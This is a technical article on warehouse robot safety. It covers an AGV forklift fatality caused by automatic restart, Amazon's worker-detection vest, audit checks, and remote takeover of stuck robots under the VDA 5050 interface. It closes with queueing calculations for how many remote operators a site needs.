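If the investigators are right, this could happen without any part of the vehicle failing. Strips of wrap often tore off pallets during loading and unloading and stuck to the forks, and employees said that these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms. Suppose a site has ten such alarms a day, and the emergency stop and reset add 30 seconds to each. Skipping those steps saves about 21 hours over 250 working days, and nearly always does no harm. Workers come to expect that the alarm means plastic and that the shortcut will work. OSHA's manual calls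 overfamiliarity the most common problem among human errors around robots, and warns that pressure to resume work leads people to miss steps.

Because the stop cleared itself, removing the strip also restarted the vehicle. The service worker in OSHA's manual was hurt the same way when cleaning a light-beam sensor. Automatic restart works well when a pedestrian crosses an aisle and walks on, but it is dangerous when someone has to touch the robot to clear the stop, because the sensor detects an empty field in both cases.

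ISO's standard for driverless trucks, *Industrial trucks* (2023), addresses this hazard in a clause headed "Avoidance of automatic restart." The rules also allow exceptions. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), the previous edition let trucks restart without person detection in certain cases, if they had more than 500 millimeters of clearance ahead or on at least one side and a risk assessment found this acceptable. That clearance can keep a person from being pinned against a wall, but it doesn't protect someone caught between two parts of the truck.

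Adding a sensor under the forks would be difficult, because the vehicle's own load would often set it off.

The instruction that could have prevented the death was in the maker's manual. The recommendation to copy such instructions into company procedures suggests that the company had not done so, though this is not stated in the account. Signs on the vehicle warned workers not to stand under raised forks, but someone kneeling for a few seconds to grab a piece of plastic may not think of that as standing under a load.

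All the recommendations concern procedures and training, which OSHA ranks among the less effective kinds of protection. An employer could also address the causes, for example by using wrap that tears less easily or trimming loose ends before a vehicle collects the pallet. The maker could require a manual reset whenever a vehicle stops with its forks raised. Requiring one after every stop might backfire, since workers who had to do dozens of needless resets a day would learn to press the button without looking.

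### Struck by a second vehicle

At 9:30 a.m. on June 12, 2021, an employee of Silgan Dispensing in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled AGV when a second AGV hit his right leg with its forks and broke his tibia. He went to the hospital. This account draws on the injury report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* and the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. Neither explains why the second vehicle didn't stop.

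Locking out the stalled AGV would have kept only that machine still. Closing the aisle would have protected the employee in Missouri from the other one, but it would not have protected the man under the forks in Washington, so a procedure has to include both steps. Closing the aisle also keeps other vehicles from queuing behind the stalled robot, ready to move as soon as the monitor clears the fault.

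US injury data had no standard code for robots when Schoonover and colleagues wrote, so cases like these are better evidence of how people get hurt than of how often.

### Amazon's signaling vest

Workers on Amazon's fenced floors used to mark out the grid cells they were about to enter so that the traffic software could route robots around those cells. They had to choose the right cells in advance, and the closed area did not move with them. In 2018, Amazon began introducing the Robotic Tech Vest, a belt and suspenders fitted with electronics. Brad Porter, then vice president of Amazon Robotics, said in HRM Online's *A new device communicates with other robots to keep workers safe* that robots could now detect a person from farther away and steer clear "without the need for the associate to explicitly mark out those zones."

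Amazon said a center in California had 25 to 30 wearers per shift. One of them, Gregory Moss, described switching on an "access path" and walking out to fetch an item that had fallen from a pod. Moss said a robot stops if it gets too close.

*Techniques for managing device interactions in a workspace* (Dietz, Shah and colleagues, 2020), an Amazon patent, describes such a vest in more detail, although the vests in use may differ. The vest sends two radio signals, one that makes a robot slow down and one that makes it stop. The patent gives example ranges of 25 to 30 meters and 5 to 7 meters, which would suit slowing and stopping respectively. Two transmitters take turns, for example every 250 milliseconds, and each checks that the other is working. The vest uses lights, sounds or vibrations to show the wearer that it is active, and a robot can show a colored light while it receives the vest's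 signal.

The vest protects its wearer only if the wearer switches it on, the batteries are charged, the receivers work, and the signal can get past rows of loaded pods. The vest stops robots by sending them a signal, so a robot that receives no signal keeps moving. The central software monitors the vest's connection and can stop the robots if it fails, but in some versions the software first waits for the connection to return. The patent gives 120 seconds, 160 seconds and five minutes as examples. The delay avoids halting the floor for every brief dropout, and one working transmitter would still protect the wearer. If both transmitters failed, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second could travel 180 meters during a 120-second wait.

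Two other Amazon patents handle a lost signal differently. *Safety compliance for mobile drive units* (Stubbs, Barbehenn and colleagues, 2018) describes making an area safe by no longer sending robots the message that instructs them to work. If robots need that message to keep moving, a broken connection also stops them. *Entity monitoring for kiva robotic floors* (Wellman, 2017) proposes a robot that follows the worker and reports their position. If the reports cease for a set time, the system triggers a general stop.

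Nearby robots can resume moving once the person wearing the vest leaves, much as the forklift in Washington did when the plastic came out. Anyone working on a stopped robot still needs its emergency stop or a lock.

### Keeping robots moving or stopping the zone

Stopping every robot in a zone is easier to understand and verify, but it loses a lot of working time. According to Wellman's patent, an entire warehouse may have to shut down for maintenance on one part of it. Suppose a floor has 750 robots spread evenly over 10,000 square meters. Stopping them all for five minutes would lose more than 60 robot-hours. A vest that stops robots within 6 meters and slows them within 27 would stop about 8 robots and slow about 160 more.

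Halting the floor for every entry also worsens the quarterback's conflict between speed and safety, and it may tempt workers to enter briefly without telling anyone. The vest removes much of that temptation, but it leaves heavy machines moving around someone who is looking at the floor and relying on a radio signal. Amazon's account doesn't include a failure rate for the vest, so outsiders cannot judge the size of that risk.

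The choice between wearing the vest and closing a block of cells should depend on the job. The vest is reasonable for walking out, picking up a fallen item and walking back, provided that robots stop promptly when its connection fails. Someone who kneels beside a stalled robot for several minutes cannot watch the traffic and does not need to move around, so closing the cells protects them better and causes little disruption. They can wear the vest as well. If the vest fails while someone is inside, the whole floor should stop until that person is out.

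### How an auditor can check

The lockout rule requires documented procedures, training and inspections at least once a year. Missing or inadequate procedures are the most-cited violation year after year, according to Reliamag's *Lockout/Tagout Reference*, so an auditor should start with the documents. Workers may not follow even a good procedure at two in the morning, when a strip of plastic has stopped the same vehicle for the fifth time, so the checks below compare the written procedure with what people do.

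| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Read the site's procedure beside the maker's manual | An instruction to press the emergency stop first appears only in the manual |
| Match long obstacle stops with emergency stops and manual resets | Many long stops end with neither |
| Match gate openings with area closures and vest activations | Someone went in before the closure, or robots resumed before that person came out |
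| Ask workers on every shift to clear a staged fault | They reach for the obstacle before the stop button |
| Sort nuisance stops by place and cause | The same cause recurs for weeks and nobody fixes it |
| Stand where workers press the reset | A rack or pod hides part of the danger area |

The logs are the best evidence, because people tend to follow the procedure when an auditor is watching. However, a stop that clears itself may only mean that a pedestrian paused in front of the robot. Looking only at stops longer than a minute removes most of those cases, and camera footage can settle some of the rest. The staged fault instead tests whether workers know what to do. OSHA's manual says workers should be able to demonstrate their competence, and a signature on a training sheet doesn't do that.

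The auditor should also ask what has changed since the last inspection. Part 3 of the R15.08 standard, which A3 (2026) published in April, emphasizes managing changes to the robots and to the place where they work. Switching to a cheaper pallet wrap that tears more often could be such a change.

Timing the full procedure also shows whether workers can complete every step within the site's target for getting a robot moving again. If the procedure takes four minutes and the target is two, workers can meet the target only by skipping steps.

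## Taking over a stuck robot from a distance

People can often get a stalled robot moving again without touching it. Erik Nieves, chief executive of Plus One Robotics, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that a robot that stops is seldom broken: "Most of the time, it's just confused." If a robot has lost its position on the map, a person at a screen can send it the information it needs, even from another country, but a floor monitor still has to go to a robot that has plastic wrap around its axle.

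### Sending a decision or steering the robot

VDA 5050, a common interface between fleet management systems and mobile robots of different makes, includes a simple form of remote guidance. Two German industry associations, VDA for the car industry and VDMA for machinery makers, develop it as a voluntary recommendation. Under the current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a robot that fails to pick up a load can mark the job as retriable and wait for a command. The command "retry" makes it try again, while "skipRetry" marks the job as failed. A remote person can also tell a lost robot where it is on the map.

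Remote driving depends much more on the connection.

| | Remote guidance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sends | A choice, a position or a click on an image | Speed and steering commands, many per second |
| What controls the motion | The robot's own software | The person |
| Delay it tolerates | Several seconds | A fraction of a second |
| If the link drops | The robot waits, or carries out the answer it has | The robot must stop itself |

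If an operator answers a robot's question three seconds late, the robot loses three seconds of work, but if the operator is steering a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second, the same delay means the robot has traveled 4.5 meters past the scene the operator was reacting to.

Losing the link is also more serious in remote driving, because the last command the robot received may have been to go forward. The robot needs a timer that halts it when commands stop arriving. If commands normally arrive every 50 milliseconds and the timer is set to 150 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels about 22 centimeters before it begins to brake, compared with 3 meters if the timer is set to two seconds.

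Robots also lose their connection while working on their own. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot keeps its order and continues to the last point on its route that the fleet software has cleared. The broker, a server that relays messages between robots and fleet software, reports that the connection has broken. Some zones require permission to enter, and that permission can expire. If it expires while a robot is inside, the robot stops unless the site has set it to carry on or leave.

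Walton College's *What Autonomous Forklifts Have to Do with Surviving a Contested Battlefield* recommends that military forklifts continue their pre-assigned missions if they lose their radio link, and reconnect later. That makes sense where an enemy may jam the signal. In a warehouse, though, remote staff can't pause a disconnected robot, which is a reason to clear it for only a short stretch of route at a time. Shorter clearances mean more braking, because the robot has to slow down whenever the next one arrives late.

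A remote pause is not a safety function, even when the link is working. VDA 5050 specifies "best effort" delivery for immediate commands, including pause, so the broker does not check that each one arrives. The robot reports when it has paused, and the operator should wait for that report before telling anyone it is safe to approach. Anyone who approaches still needs the emergency stop.

Some products combine guidance and driving. Third Wave Automation, a Californian company, makes forklifts with four modes, including fully autonomous and remote assist, according to Forkliftaction's *Autonomous forklift platform receives major funding injection* (2024). A buyer therefore has to ask, for each mode, what the remote person can do and what the truck does when the link fails.

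### A takeover, step by step

VDA 5050 does not include remote driving, so makers usually add it separately for each type of robot. A site with robots from four makers could end up with four remote-control systems, none of which reports the human driver's actions to the fleet software. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, a 2026 conference paper from Dortmund by Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, proposes an extension that would add remote driving to the common interface.

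Suppose a loaded AMR has stopped in front of a pallet that someone left in an aisle. The robot's software stores a description of its capabilities, such as its cameras and the type of control commands it accepts. The fleet software can request this description at any time, and it excludes robots that don't support remote driving so the operator cannot select one by mistake.

The operator presses start on a web page. The request goes to a program that Wagner and colleagues call the Teleoperation Extension, and the robot receives an instruction to begin. Control then passes to the extension. All manual commands for remote driving must go through it, and it checks each one before forwarding it to the robot.

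In normal operation, the fleet software's routing service reserves stretches of floor for each robot so that no other robot enters them. A robot under human control no longer follows a planned route, so the extension requests routes and reserves space for it. The operator can also reserve or release space from the web page. The reservation keeps other robots in the fleet out of that space, but it does not keep out pedestrians or people driving ordinary forklifts.

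The robot sends video to a streaming server, and the operator's browser fetches it from there, so a second person can watch without adding to the robot's workload. The operator's commands go to the robot 20 times a second at about 14 bytes each, or roughly 2 kilobits per second. The video uses 2 megabits per second, which is nearly all the traffic.

Once the robot is past the pallet, the operator ends the session. Settings in the fleet software determine whether the robot then waits where it is, parks, or accepts only a specific task. The software must also skip the interrupted job, restart it, or assign its remaining steps to the same robot. Skipping suits a job that someone has since finished by hand, and restarting suits a robot that had not yet picked anything up. Assigning the remaining steps suits a loaded robot, because a restart would send it back to collect a load it is already carrying.

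### Manual and intervened modes in the current standard

VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 of its standard in April. The listed new features include zones for freely navigating robots and a way for robots to share their planned paths, but not remote driving. The standard defines two modes, "intervened" and "manual", in which a person takes over from the fleet software and can control the robot's steering, speed and load-handling equipment. It does not specify messages for sending these commands remotely.

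The two modes differ mainly in what happens to the robot's order. A robot in intervened mode keeps its order, which the fleet software may update, and continues it if the robot switches directly back to automatic. A robot in manual mode clears its order immediately and does nothing until it gets a new one. If an intervened robot detects that it can no longer continue, it has to switch to manual.

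Intervened mode saves time, but the robot can start moving as soon as the operator hands it back. The operator should make sure nobody is near the robot before handing it back, as when resetting it after an emergency stop. With manual mode, someone or something has to issue a new order first, which gives people a chance to move away.

An intervened robot also gives up its zone permissions, even if it is standing in a zone that requires one, and requests no new ones. VDA suggests that the fleet software can keep tracking the robot and decide whether to let others in. Wagner and colleagues' extension is firmer because it reserves the space. But their design doesn't fit version 3.0 perfectly, because it ends remote driving with an immediate command. The only immediate command that version 3.0 lets the fleet software send to an intervened robot is to cancel its order, and in manual mode it may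 send none. A robot in either mode would have to make an exception for the command that ends remote driving.

The same rule bars the fleet software from sending its ordinary pause command to a robot that someone is driving. The driver, the robot's scanner and anyone within reach of the emergency stop can still halt it.

### Delay in the network and in the rest of the chain

Wagner and colleagues tested the communication without a moving robot or a human driver. Software generated the messages that one robot and its fleet software would exchange over a private 5G network. The main tests used a simulated radio link, and another sent the messages over the air.

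On the simulated link, messages from the robot took about 20 milliseconds on average in normal operation and about 11 during remote driving, even though the video added traffic. This is probably because a modem already sending steadily does not have to request a new transmission slot for each message. Video took about 10 milliseconds on the simulated link and 15 over the air. The averages leave out delays of up to 60 milliseconds at the start of a session, caused by a burst of stored video.

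All these figures are for data sent from the robot to the control room. The paper gives no delay for steering commands, which go the other way. The video was a test pattern, and the measurement covered only the trip from the robot's modem to the streaming server, so it excluded the time taken by the camera, compression, browser and screen.

Those parts can take much longer than the network. Pollen Robotics' *Latency and network insights* reports that an event in front of a robot's camera took 88 milliseconds to appear to the operator on an ordinary display and 135 in a virtual-reality headset. This was not a warehouse robot, but an earlier study of robotic forklifts, cited by Wagner and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. About 60 percent of the delay from camera to screen arose while the sensor was capturing the image, and a faster network would not reduce that portion.

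Physical distance adds little delay. In a demonstration between Ilmenau and Karlsruhe, Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, remotely drove a modified forklift from 260 kilometers away. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers that distance in about 1.3 milliseconds, although internet routing adds more time.

The driver's reaction time is the longest delay in remote driving. If the picture takes 88 milliseconds to arrive, the driver takes half a second to react and the next command takes 50 milliseconds to go out, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels almost a meter before it starts to brake. At 0.3 meters per second, it travels about 20 centimeters. A low speed limit during remote driving therefore shortens this distance far more than saving a few milliseconds on the radio link, and it adds little time when the robot only has to get round a pallet.

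The results also don't show what happens on a crowded network. The simulated link had spare capacity, so messages got through without congestion or loss. If a power cut or a bad map update stalled 20 robots at once, driving them all would take 40 megabits per second for video alone, on a network that the rest of the fleet also uses. Wagner and colleagues plan to test larger fleets.

### What vendors report from their own operations

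Symbotic's robots travel at more than 20 miles per hour inside a storage structure. When one cannot recover by itself, perhaps because a case has an open flap or sits crooked on the shelf, a remote operator replays the failed attempt, looks at the case through the onboard cameras, and guides the robot along ten axes of motion to move the case into its payload bay or onto a shelf. The operator also receives readings such as motor forces, which help show how hard the robot is pushing when the camera images don't make that clear. Without remote control, staff would have to shut down a small section of the structure and go in.

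Symbotic says remote takeover can now correct "nearly ninety percent" of recovery situations, but it gives this figure on an undated page without a count of cases. The figure covers only robots that had already failed to recover on their own. The remaining tenth probably includes the messiest jobs, such as spills, so workers may go in less often but face harder work when they do.

Plus One Robotics uses remote guidance for robot arms that pick parcels. When the vision software has low confidence, or a pick fails, a remote worker whom the company calls a "crew chief" looks at the robot's camera image and clicks on the item to grasp. The robot then plans and makes the movement. *Robots Work, People Rule* (Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, about 2022), a paper by three of the company's engineers, puts the time for this at five to six seconds, compared with minutes for someone who has to walk to the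 machine.

Nieves gave almost the same figure in 2024, about six seconds, and did not expect it to fall much further. A robot working at the 25 picks a minute that parcel companies want would miss two or three picks during such a wait. Both wait times come from the vendor, but they are plausible for a single click on a picture.

*Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, is the oldest account and describes Cognicept, a Singapore company that offered remote help for other firms' robots. In early 2019, 14 operators received alerts from robots in trouble, looked through the robots' cameras, and either steered them free or corrected their position on the map. The first customer was Savioke, whose 60 delivery robots worked in hotels. The young company forecast, rather than measured, a drop in failure rates from around 25 percent in some cases to 1 percent.

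One of Cognicept's cases shows the limits of remote help. A robot was sending strange error codes, and the video revealed that a drunk wedding guest had taken it up to a hotel room to show friends. No steering command could solve that, so the operator called the hotel staff and told them where to find the robot.

Phantom Auto tried the most ambitious version, in which a person drives a forklift remotely all day. In *Scaling teleoperation of next-gen material handling equipment* (Crowe, 2021), the company described drivers thousands of miles away who could switch between vehicles and sites from their desktops. Forkliftaction's *Driving forklifts from home* cited co-founder Elliot Katz as saying that about a dozen warehouses in the United States and Europe had the technology. Some of this use was at an early stage, and one customer, Kenco, was trying the technology in a 10,000-square-foot innovation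 lab.

Phantom Auto shut down in March 2024. It had raised about $95 million and had about 100 employees, according to CTech's *Remote driving startup Phantom Auto announces closure, lays off over 100 employees*. Founder Shai Magzimof blamed market conditions and insufficient funding, among other factors. In Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down*, Katz says the company "failed", less than a year after an investment of $25 million. Neither founder mentions an accident or a technical fault, so the closure is weak evidence against the technology, though it may be stronger evidence of a problem with the economics. Remote driving saves the walk between trucks and widens the choice of drivers, but every moving truck still needs a driver.

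The German start-up enabl connects remote drivers to forklifts at several sites and charges by use. The logistics company DB Schenker began using the service in Kassel in late 2024 after nine months of testing, heise online's *Remote forklift trucks* reported. At the launch, enabl's chief executive, Julian Wadephul, said in Construction World's *DB Schenker Uses Remote-Controlled Forklifts* that the company's safety concept allowed the forklifts to run without a support driver. By February 2026, the trucks could also drive some routes partly by themselves, according to SICK's *Remote material handling in logistics re-imagined* (2026). SICK supplies the trucks' sensors, and its account gives no figures for accidents, stoppages or the number of trucks.

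In June 2026, Robotics & Automation News (2026) covered a plan by Third Wave to automate forklifts made by Raymond. The trucks would drive themselves, and a remote operator would intervene "in seconds" when one needed help, but the first truck had not yet reached the market. According to the announcement, one operator can typically manage up to ten trucks. Woven Capital's *Third Wave Automation Announces Technology* repeats this claim in nearly the same words, but Woven Capital is a Toyota fund that has invested in Third Wave, so the two pages amount to one source.

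### How a remote intervention can go wrong

A camera shows only part of what a person beside the robot can see. The dock coordinator who died in Washington was probably bending or kneeling under raised forks, and a forward-facing camera could have shown an empty aisle. An operator who relied on it might have told the truck to continue. Katz told Forkliftaction that Phantom Auto added microphones so that a remote driver could hear someone behind the truck shout a warning. Such a warning depends on the person noticing the truck first.

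A wider view helps an operator who is taking over a stuck robot. *VR Remote of Autonomous Mobile Robot from INESC TEC Using RICOH*, a forum post about a Portuguese research project, describes an operator doing this with a virtual-reality headset, pedals and a 360-degree camera. But a headset can add delay (47 milliseconds in Pollen Robotics' measurements). If the robot is standing still, it is often simpler to radio someone on the floor and ask who is nearby.

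Frozen video is more dangerous than slow video because it can be harder to notice. A driver notices a lag after a turn or two, but may take several seconds to realize that the picture has stopped, particularly in a long, empty aisle where the view barely changes as the robot moves. The control screen can guard against this by showing how old the picture is and blocking forward commands once that age passes a limit.

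Operators can also act on the wrong robot. Quick switching between vehicles is a benefit, as Phantom Auto claimed, but a warehouse may have hundreds of identical robots in aisles that look alike. VDA 5050's suggested message addresses include each robot's serial number, which ensures that a command reaches the robot the operator selected but doesn't help if the operator selected the wrong one. VDA 5050 also allows immediate commands that switch on a light or sound, so an operator can check, on video or with someone on the floor, that the robot on the screen is the one that will move. Bilge Mutlu, who directs a human-computer interaction lab at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Communications of the ACM that constantly switching between types of robot could also burn operators out.

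Someone under pressure to restart a robot may also override a safety stop that was correct. On enabl's forklifts, according to SICK, the safety scanners can slow or stop the truck whatever the remote driver commands. Phantom Auto also paired its remote driving with a safety scanner. The scanner should be able to overrule the driver, but this means a remote driver cannot free a robot wedged against a rack, because the rack is permanently in the robot's stop field. Managers may then want to let remote staff bypass the scanner. It is safer to reserve any bypass for a trained person beside the robot, moving it at crawling speed, since only that person can tell whether the object in the field is a rack or someone's leg.

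VDA 5050 leaves some room for mistakes here. It distinguishes an emergency stop that someone must acknowledge at the robot from a facility-wide one that staff acknowledge remotely. But many robots also have a pause button, and if the site allows it, a remote command can restart a robot that someone paused by hand. A worker who presses pause and reaches in for a fallen box may believe the robot will stay still. Sites can switch this option off, but if they keep it, they need to teach everyone on the floor that a remote command can restart a paused robot, and which button prevents that.

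A channel that lets a distant employee move a robot could also let an intruder move it. VDA puts cybersecurity outside the scope of its standard and leaves protection to whoever configures the broker. Someone who could send messages through a badly protected broker might cancel orders, restart paused robots or give a robot a false position. The scanner would still stop the robot for a person in its field, but it would not keep the robot from taking a load to the wrong place or blocking a fire exit. The intruder might also be able to watch through the cameras.

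Wagner and colleagues switched encryption off in their main tests with MQTT, the messaging system that VDA 5050 uses. An alternative they tested, which encrypts traffic by default, had almost the same delay and sent only a little more data, so encryption is unlikely to make remote driving too slow. Symbotic mentions "robust security protocols" on its network but does not describe them. Buyers should ask who can log in, how quickly a former employee loses access, and whether the system records each command under a person's name. Those records also matter for the legal duties of remote staff.

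### Turning interventions into training data

Every intervention provides an example of a situation the robot could not handle and how a person handled it. Nieves calls such edge cases the most valuable data a system can have. Symbotic looks for patterns in its interventions. FreightWaves' *This autonomous forklift isn't afraid to ask for help* describes a similar plan at Third Wave to share what one truck learns from a person's help with the whole fleet.

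The most detailed figures come from Suay and colleagues. Plus One installed a vision model, trained on about 9,000 images, at a working site and ran it for 15 weeks. A person had to help in about 23,000 of roughly 36,000 picking cycles. At five or six seconds each, that came to around 35 hours of clicking, so the site could keep running even though the model needed help nearly two-thirds of the time.

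The engineers then retrained the model on the cases that people had handled. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds objects in images. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.82 on images from the new site and fell only from 0.952 to 0.945 on the original test images, so the model had forgotten very little. The result supports the idea, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the images used to score the new model were separate from those used to train it. It also doesn't report how often the robot asked for help afterwards, which is the figure a warehouse would care about.

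Plus One selects and labels interventions before training on them, and deliberately leaves some out. Nieves gave the example of a box that bursts and spills its contents. A robot might learn to pick up each item and put it on the conveyor, which would jam sorting equipment built for whole parcels. Any answer given in a hurry needs the same care. If operators habitually press "retry" when a robot stops for something on the floor, a model trained on their answers may learn that such stops do not matter.

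Outsourcing can give the contractor data that the robot company needs. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, warned that a robot company that pays others to rescue its machines loses "the direct knowledge of when their robot needs help." Cognicept, meanwhile, was using its customers' failures to train its own software. Starship Technologies, which runs delivery robots, kept the work in-house, mainly because it considered the operator's job highly skilled. A company that outsources can use its contract to ask for the records, including the video and sensor data from before the call for help.

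If nobody reviews the interventions, the robots keep needing help with the same problems. Remote help can make the repetition harder to notice. When a floor monitor has to walk to the same column five times a night, somebody soon complains. But when a remote operator clears each stop in six seconds, the people on site may never hear of it, and the operator, who sees alerts from many places, may not notice that the stops share a cause. If that cause is physical, such as a leaking roof, retraining won't fix it.

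The records can also disappear. A VDA 5050 robot keeps a list of the immediate commands it has received, with their results, until the fleet software tells it to clear the list. VDA recommends doing this as soon as practical so that the list doesn't grow too long. Unless the fleet software saves a copy first, clearing the list erases the robot's record of what remote staff told it to do. A useful record would also include who gave the command, what that person could see at the time, and what the floor monitor found, if one went to look.

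## Deciding when to call a person, whom to call and how many are needed

A robot that calls for help too readily takes an operator away from robots that need help more. If it waits too long, it may block an aisle or put a load in the wrong place. Each site has to decide when a robot should call. That decision and the time each call takes largely determine how many operators the site needs.

### Triggers for a help request

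Four conditions can trigger a call, and a site can set each of them too low or too high.

| Trigger | Example | Calls too readily | Calls too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Vision software gives similar scores to two boxes | Operators confirm choices that were already right | The robot acts on wrong choices |
| No progress for a set time | A pallet blocks the aisle | Robots call about pedestrians who are about to move | A blocked aisle goes unnoticed |
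| Repeated retries | Forks fail to enter a pallet | Operators handle failures that one more attempt would fix | The robot keeps pushing and breaks the pallet |
| A safety stop that does not clear | Something stays in the stop field | Operators get used to nuisance stops and dismiss the call | A trapped person waits for help |

All four require the robot to detect that it has a problem. A robot won't call if its vision software gives a wrong result with high confidence, or if it has lost power or its connection. The fleet management system can cover lost power and lost connections by calling a person when a robot's status reports stop arriving. It can also combine related calls. If five robots get stuck beside the same column within ten minutes, one call about the column is more useful than a separate call for each robot.

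For mistakes that cost only time, a site can work out the confidence threshold. A call is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of a call

Suppose a call takes six minutes of a robot's time, including the wait for an operator, and a misplaced load takes an hour of work to find and move. At a 10 percent chance of error, calling and not calling lose the same amount of time on average, so the robot should call whenever its confidence is below 90 percent. If a mistake takes only ten minutes to fix, the robot should call when its confidence is below 40 percent.

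The rule assumes that the operator gets the answer right and that the confidence scores match real success rates. A site can check the scores against its logs. Of the picks that the software rated at 90 percent, about nine in ten should have succeeded. If only seven in ten did, the robot is failing at many picks that it should have referred to a person. New packaging or lighting can make the scores less accurate, so the site needs to repeat the check.

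When operators are busy, robots wait longer for an answer, so the rule favors guessing more often. That is acceptable when a robot is choosing between two parcels, but not when an object in the aisle might be a person. In that case, the safety-rated stop should apply however long the queue is.

### The fan-out formula

The best-known estimate of how many robots one person can run comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. The number of robots per person, or fan-out, is:

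fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A robot that runs for two hours and then needs 90 seconds of help has a fan-out of 81. While it runs, the operator has time to help 80 other robots for 90 seconds each, which makes 81 robots including the first.

Interaction time is hard to measure because it includes working out what has happened as well as clicking or steering. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead calculates interaction effort from how long robots stayed active and how many a person could operate. This method suits a control room, where an operator can spend a minute studying a camera image without leaving a trace in the log.

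The formula is useful for comparing designs. Halving the interaction time raises fan-out about as much as doubling the neglect time, so a clearer camera view may help as much as a much more reliable robot. But an operator could reach the upper limit of 81 only if every call arrived just as the previous one ended.

### What happens when calls arrive at random

In practice, two robots may call within the same minute, and then none may call for ten minutes. Sixty robots that each need 90 seconds of help every two hours make 30 calls an hour, which keeps the operator busy for 45 minutes of that hour, or 75 percent of the time. Even with that spare time, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 4.5 minutes before help begins, and about one call in seven waits more than ten minutes.

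| Robots | Operators | Calls per hour | Time busy | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 15 | 38% | 0.9 |
| 45 | 1 | 22.5 | 56% | 1.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 30 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 70 | 1 | 35 | 88% | 10.5 |
| 120 | 2 | 60 | 75% | 1.9 |

The wait rises steeply as the operator's spare time runs out. Going from 60 robots to 70 adds a sixth to the workload and more than doubles the wait.

When two operators share 120 robots, each is as busy as one operator with 60, but the average wait falls from 4.5 minutes to about 1.9 because a call waits only when both are occupied. This is a reason to pool remote staff across sites, as some vendors' centers do, provided that every operator can handle every type of robot in the pool.

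These figures assume that calls arrive randomly and independently, that operators take them in order, and that handling times vary widely around the 90-second average. The wait depends on that variation as well as on the average. If every call took exactly 90 seconds, the wait with 60 robots would be about 2.3 minutes. If 95 percent of calls took one minute and the other 5 percent took 11 minutes, the average would still be 90 seconds, but the wait would rise to seven minutes. Operators can avoid much of that increase by passing long jobs to someone else.

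The calculation also ignores that a robot already waiting for help cannot call again. Allowing for this cuts the average wait with 60 robots to about 3.3 minutes. With the 81 robots the formula permits, the operator would be busy 92 percent of the time and the average wait would be about ten minutes.

### How patience can shorten the wait

Suppose each of the 60 robots stops unexpectedly five times an hour, usually because of traffic or a pedestrian. Of these stops, 20 percent last more than 10 seconds, 10 percent more than 30 seconds and 5 percent more than 60 seconds. Calls take 90 seconds on average, including those where the robot turns out to be fine.

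In this example, robots get help sooner if they wait longer before calling. If they call after 10 seconds, they make 60 calls an hour, and one operator can handle only 40. If they call after 30 seconds, they make 30 calls an hour and the average wait is 4.5 minutes, so help begins about five minutes after a robot stops. If they call after a minute, they make only 15 calls an hour and the average wait drops to 0.9 minutes, so help begins less than two minutes after the stop.

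The numbers are invented, and a real system would cancel the call if a robot freed itself while waiting. But when the desk is busy, making robots call earlier can slow help down. Varying the wait before a call by location works better. A robot in a wide storage aisle can wait a minute, while one blocking a fire exit should call at once and go to the front of the queue.

### When many robots fail together

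The assumption that calls are independent fails when the operator is under the most pressure. If a bad map update stops 20 of the 60 robots, one operator needs 30 minutes to clear them, and each waits about 14 minutes on average, if no other calls come in. But the other 40 robots still make 20 calls an hour, which take up half of the operator's time, so the queue takes about an hour to clear.

Adding a permanent second operator for such events would be expensive. A site can instead train dispatchers or floor staff to take calls during a surge, and give operators a way to handle the robots as a group. If one bad map caused all 20 stops, restoring the old map may fix most of them at once, while robots helped one by one would run into the same fault again.

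Twenty stopped robots can also block other robots, which then send calls of their own. Someone has to recognize a common cause early and, if necessary, stop sending new work into the area. An operator clearing one call after another may be too busy to notice, so the software should flag any sudden cluster of calls that share a place, robot model or recent update.

### Novice and expert operators

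The calculations so far treat operators as interchangeable. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with different levels of experience differ in when they step in and how useful their help is. The 27 participants were staff members and PhD students from CSIRO (Australia's national research agency) and Monash University: 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate knowledge of robotics and AI, and five experienced operators.

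Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel networks, on a screen showing a map, camera views and status information. They could intervene once in each scenario, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers set the reference time for an intervention at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned failure point. They then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to measure how much of the tunnels the robot covered.

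Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself and intervened closer to the planned failure. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

The experienced operators also placed their waypoints more consistently and steered the robot away from the trouble. In the first scenario, novices and intermediates directed it into a narrow tunnel. The robot covered more ground after experienced or intermediate participants intervened than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference and sometimes reduced the area covered.

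Novices nonetheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates, although only 19 participants answered this question. A supervisor should therefore not judge a new operator's readiness by asking how confident they feel.

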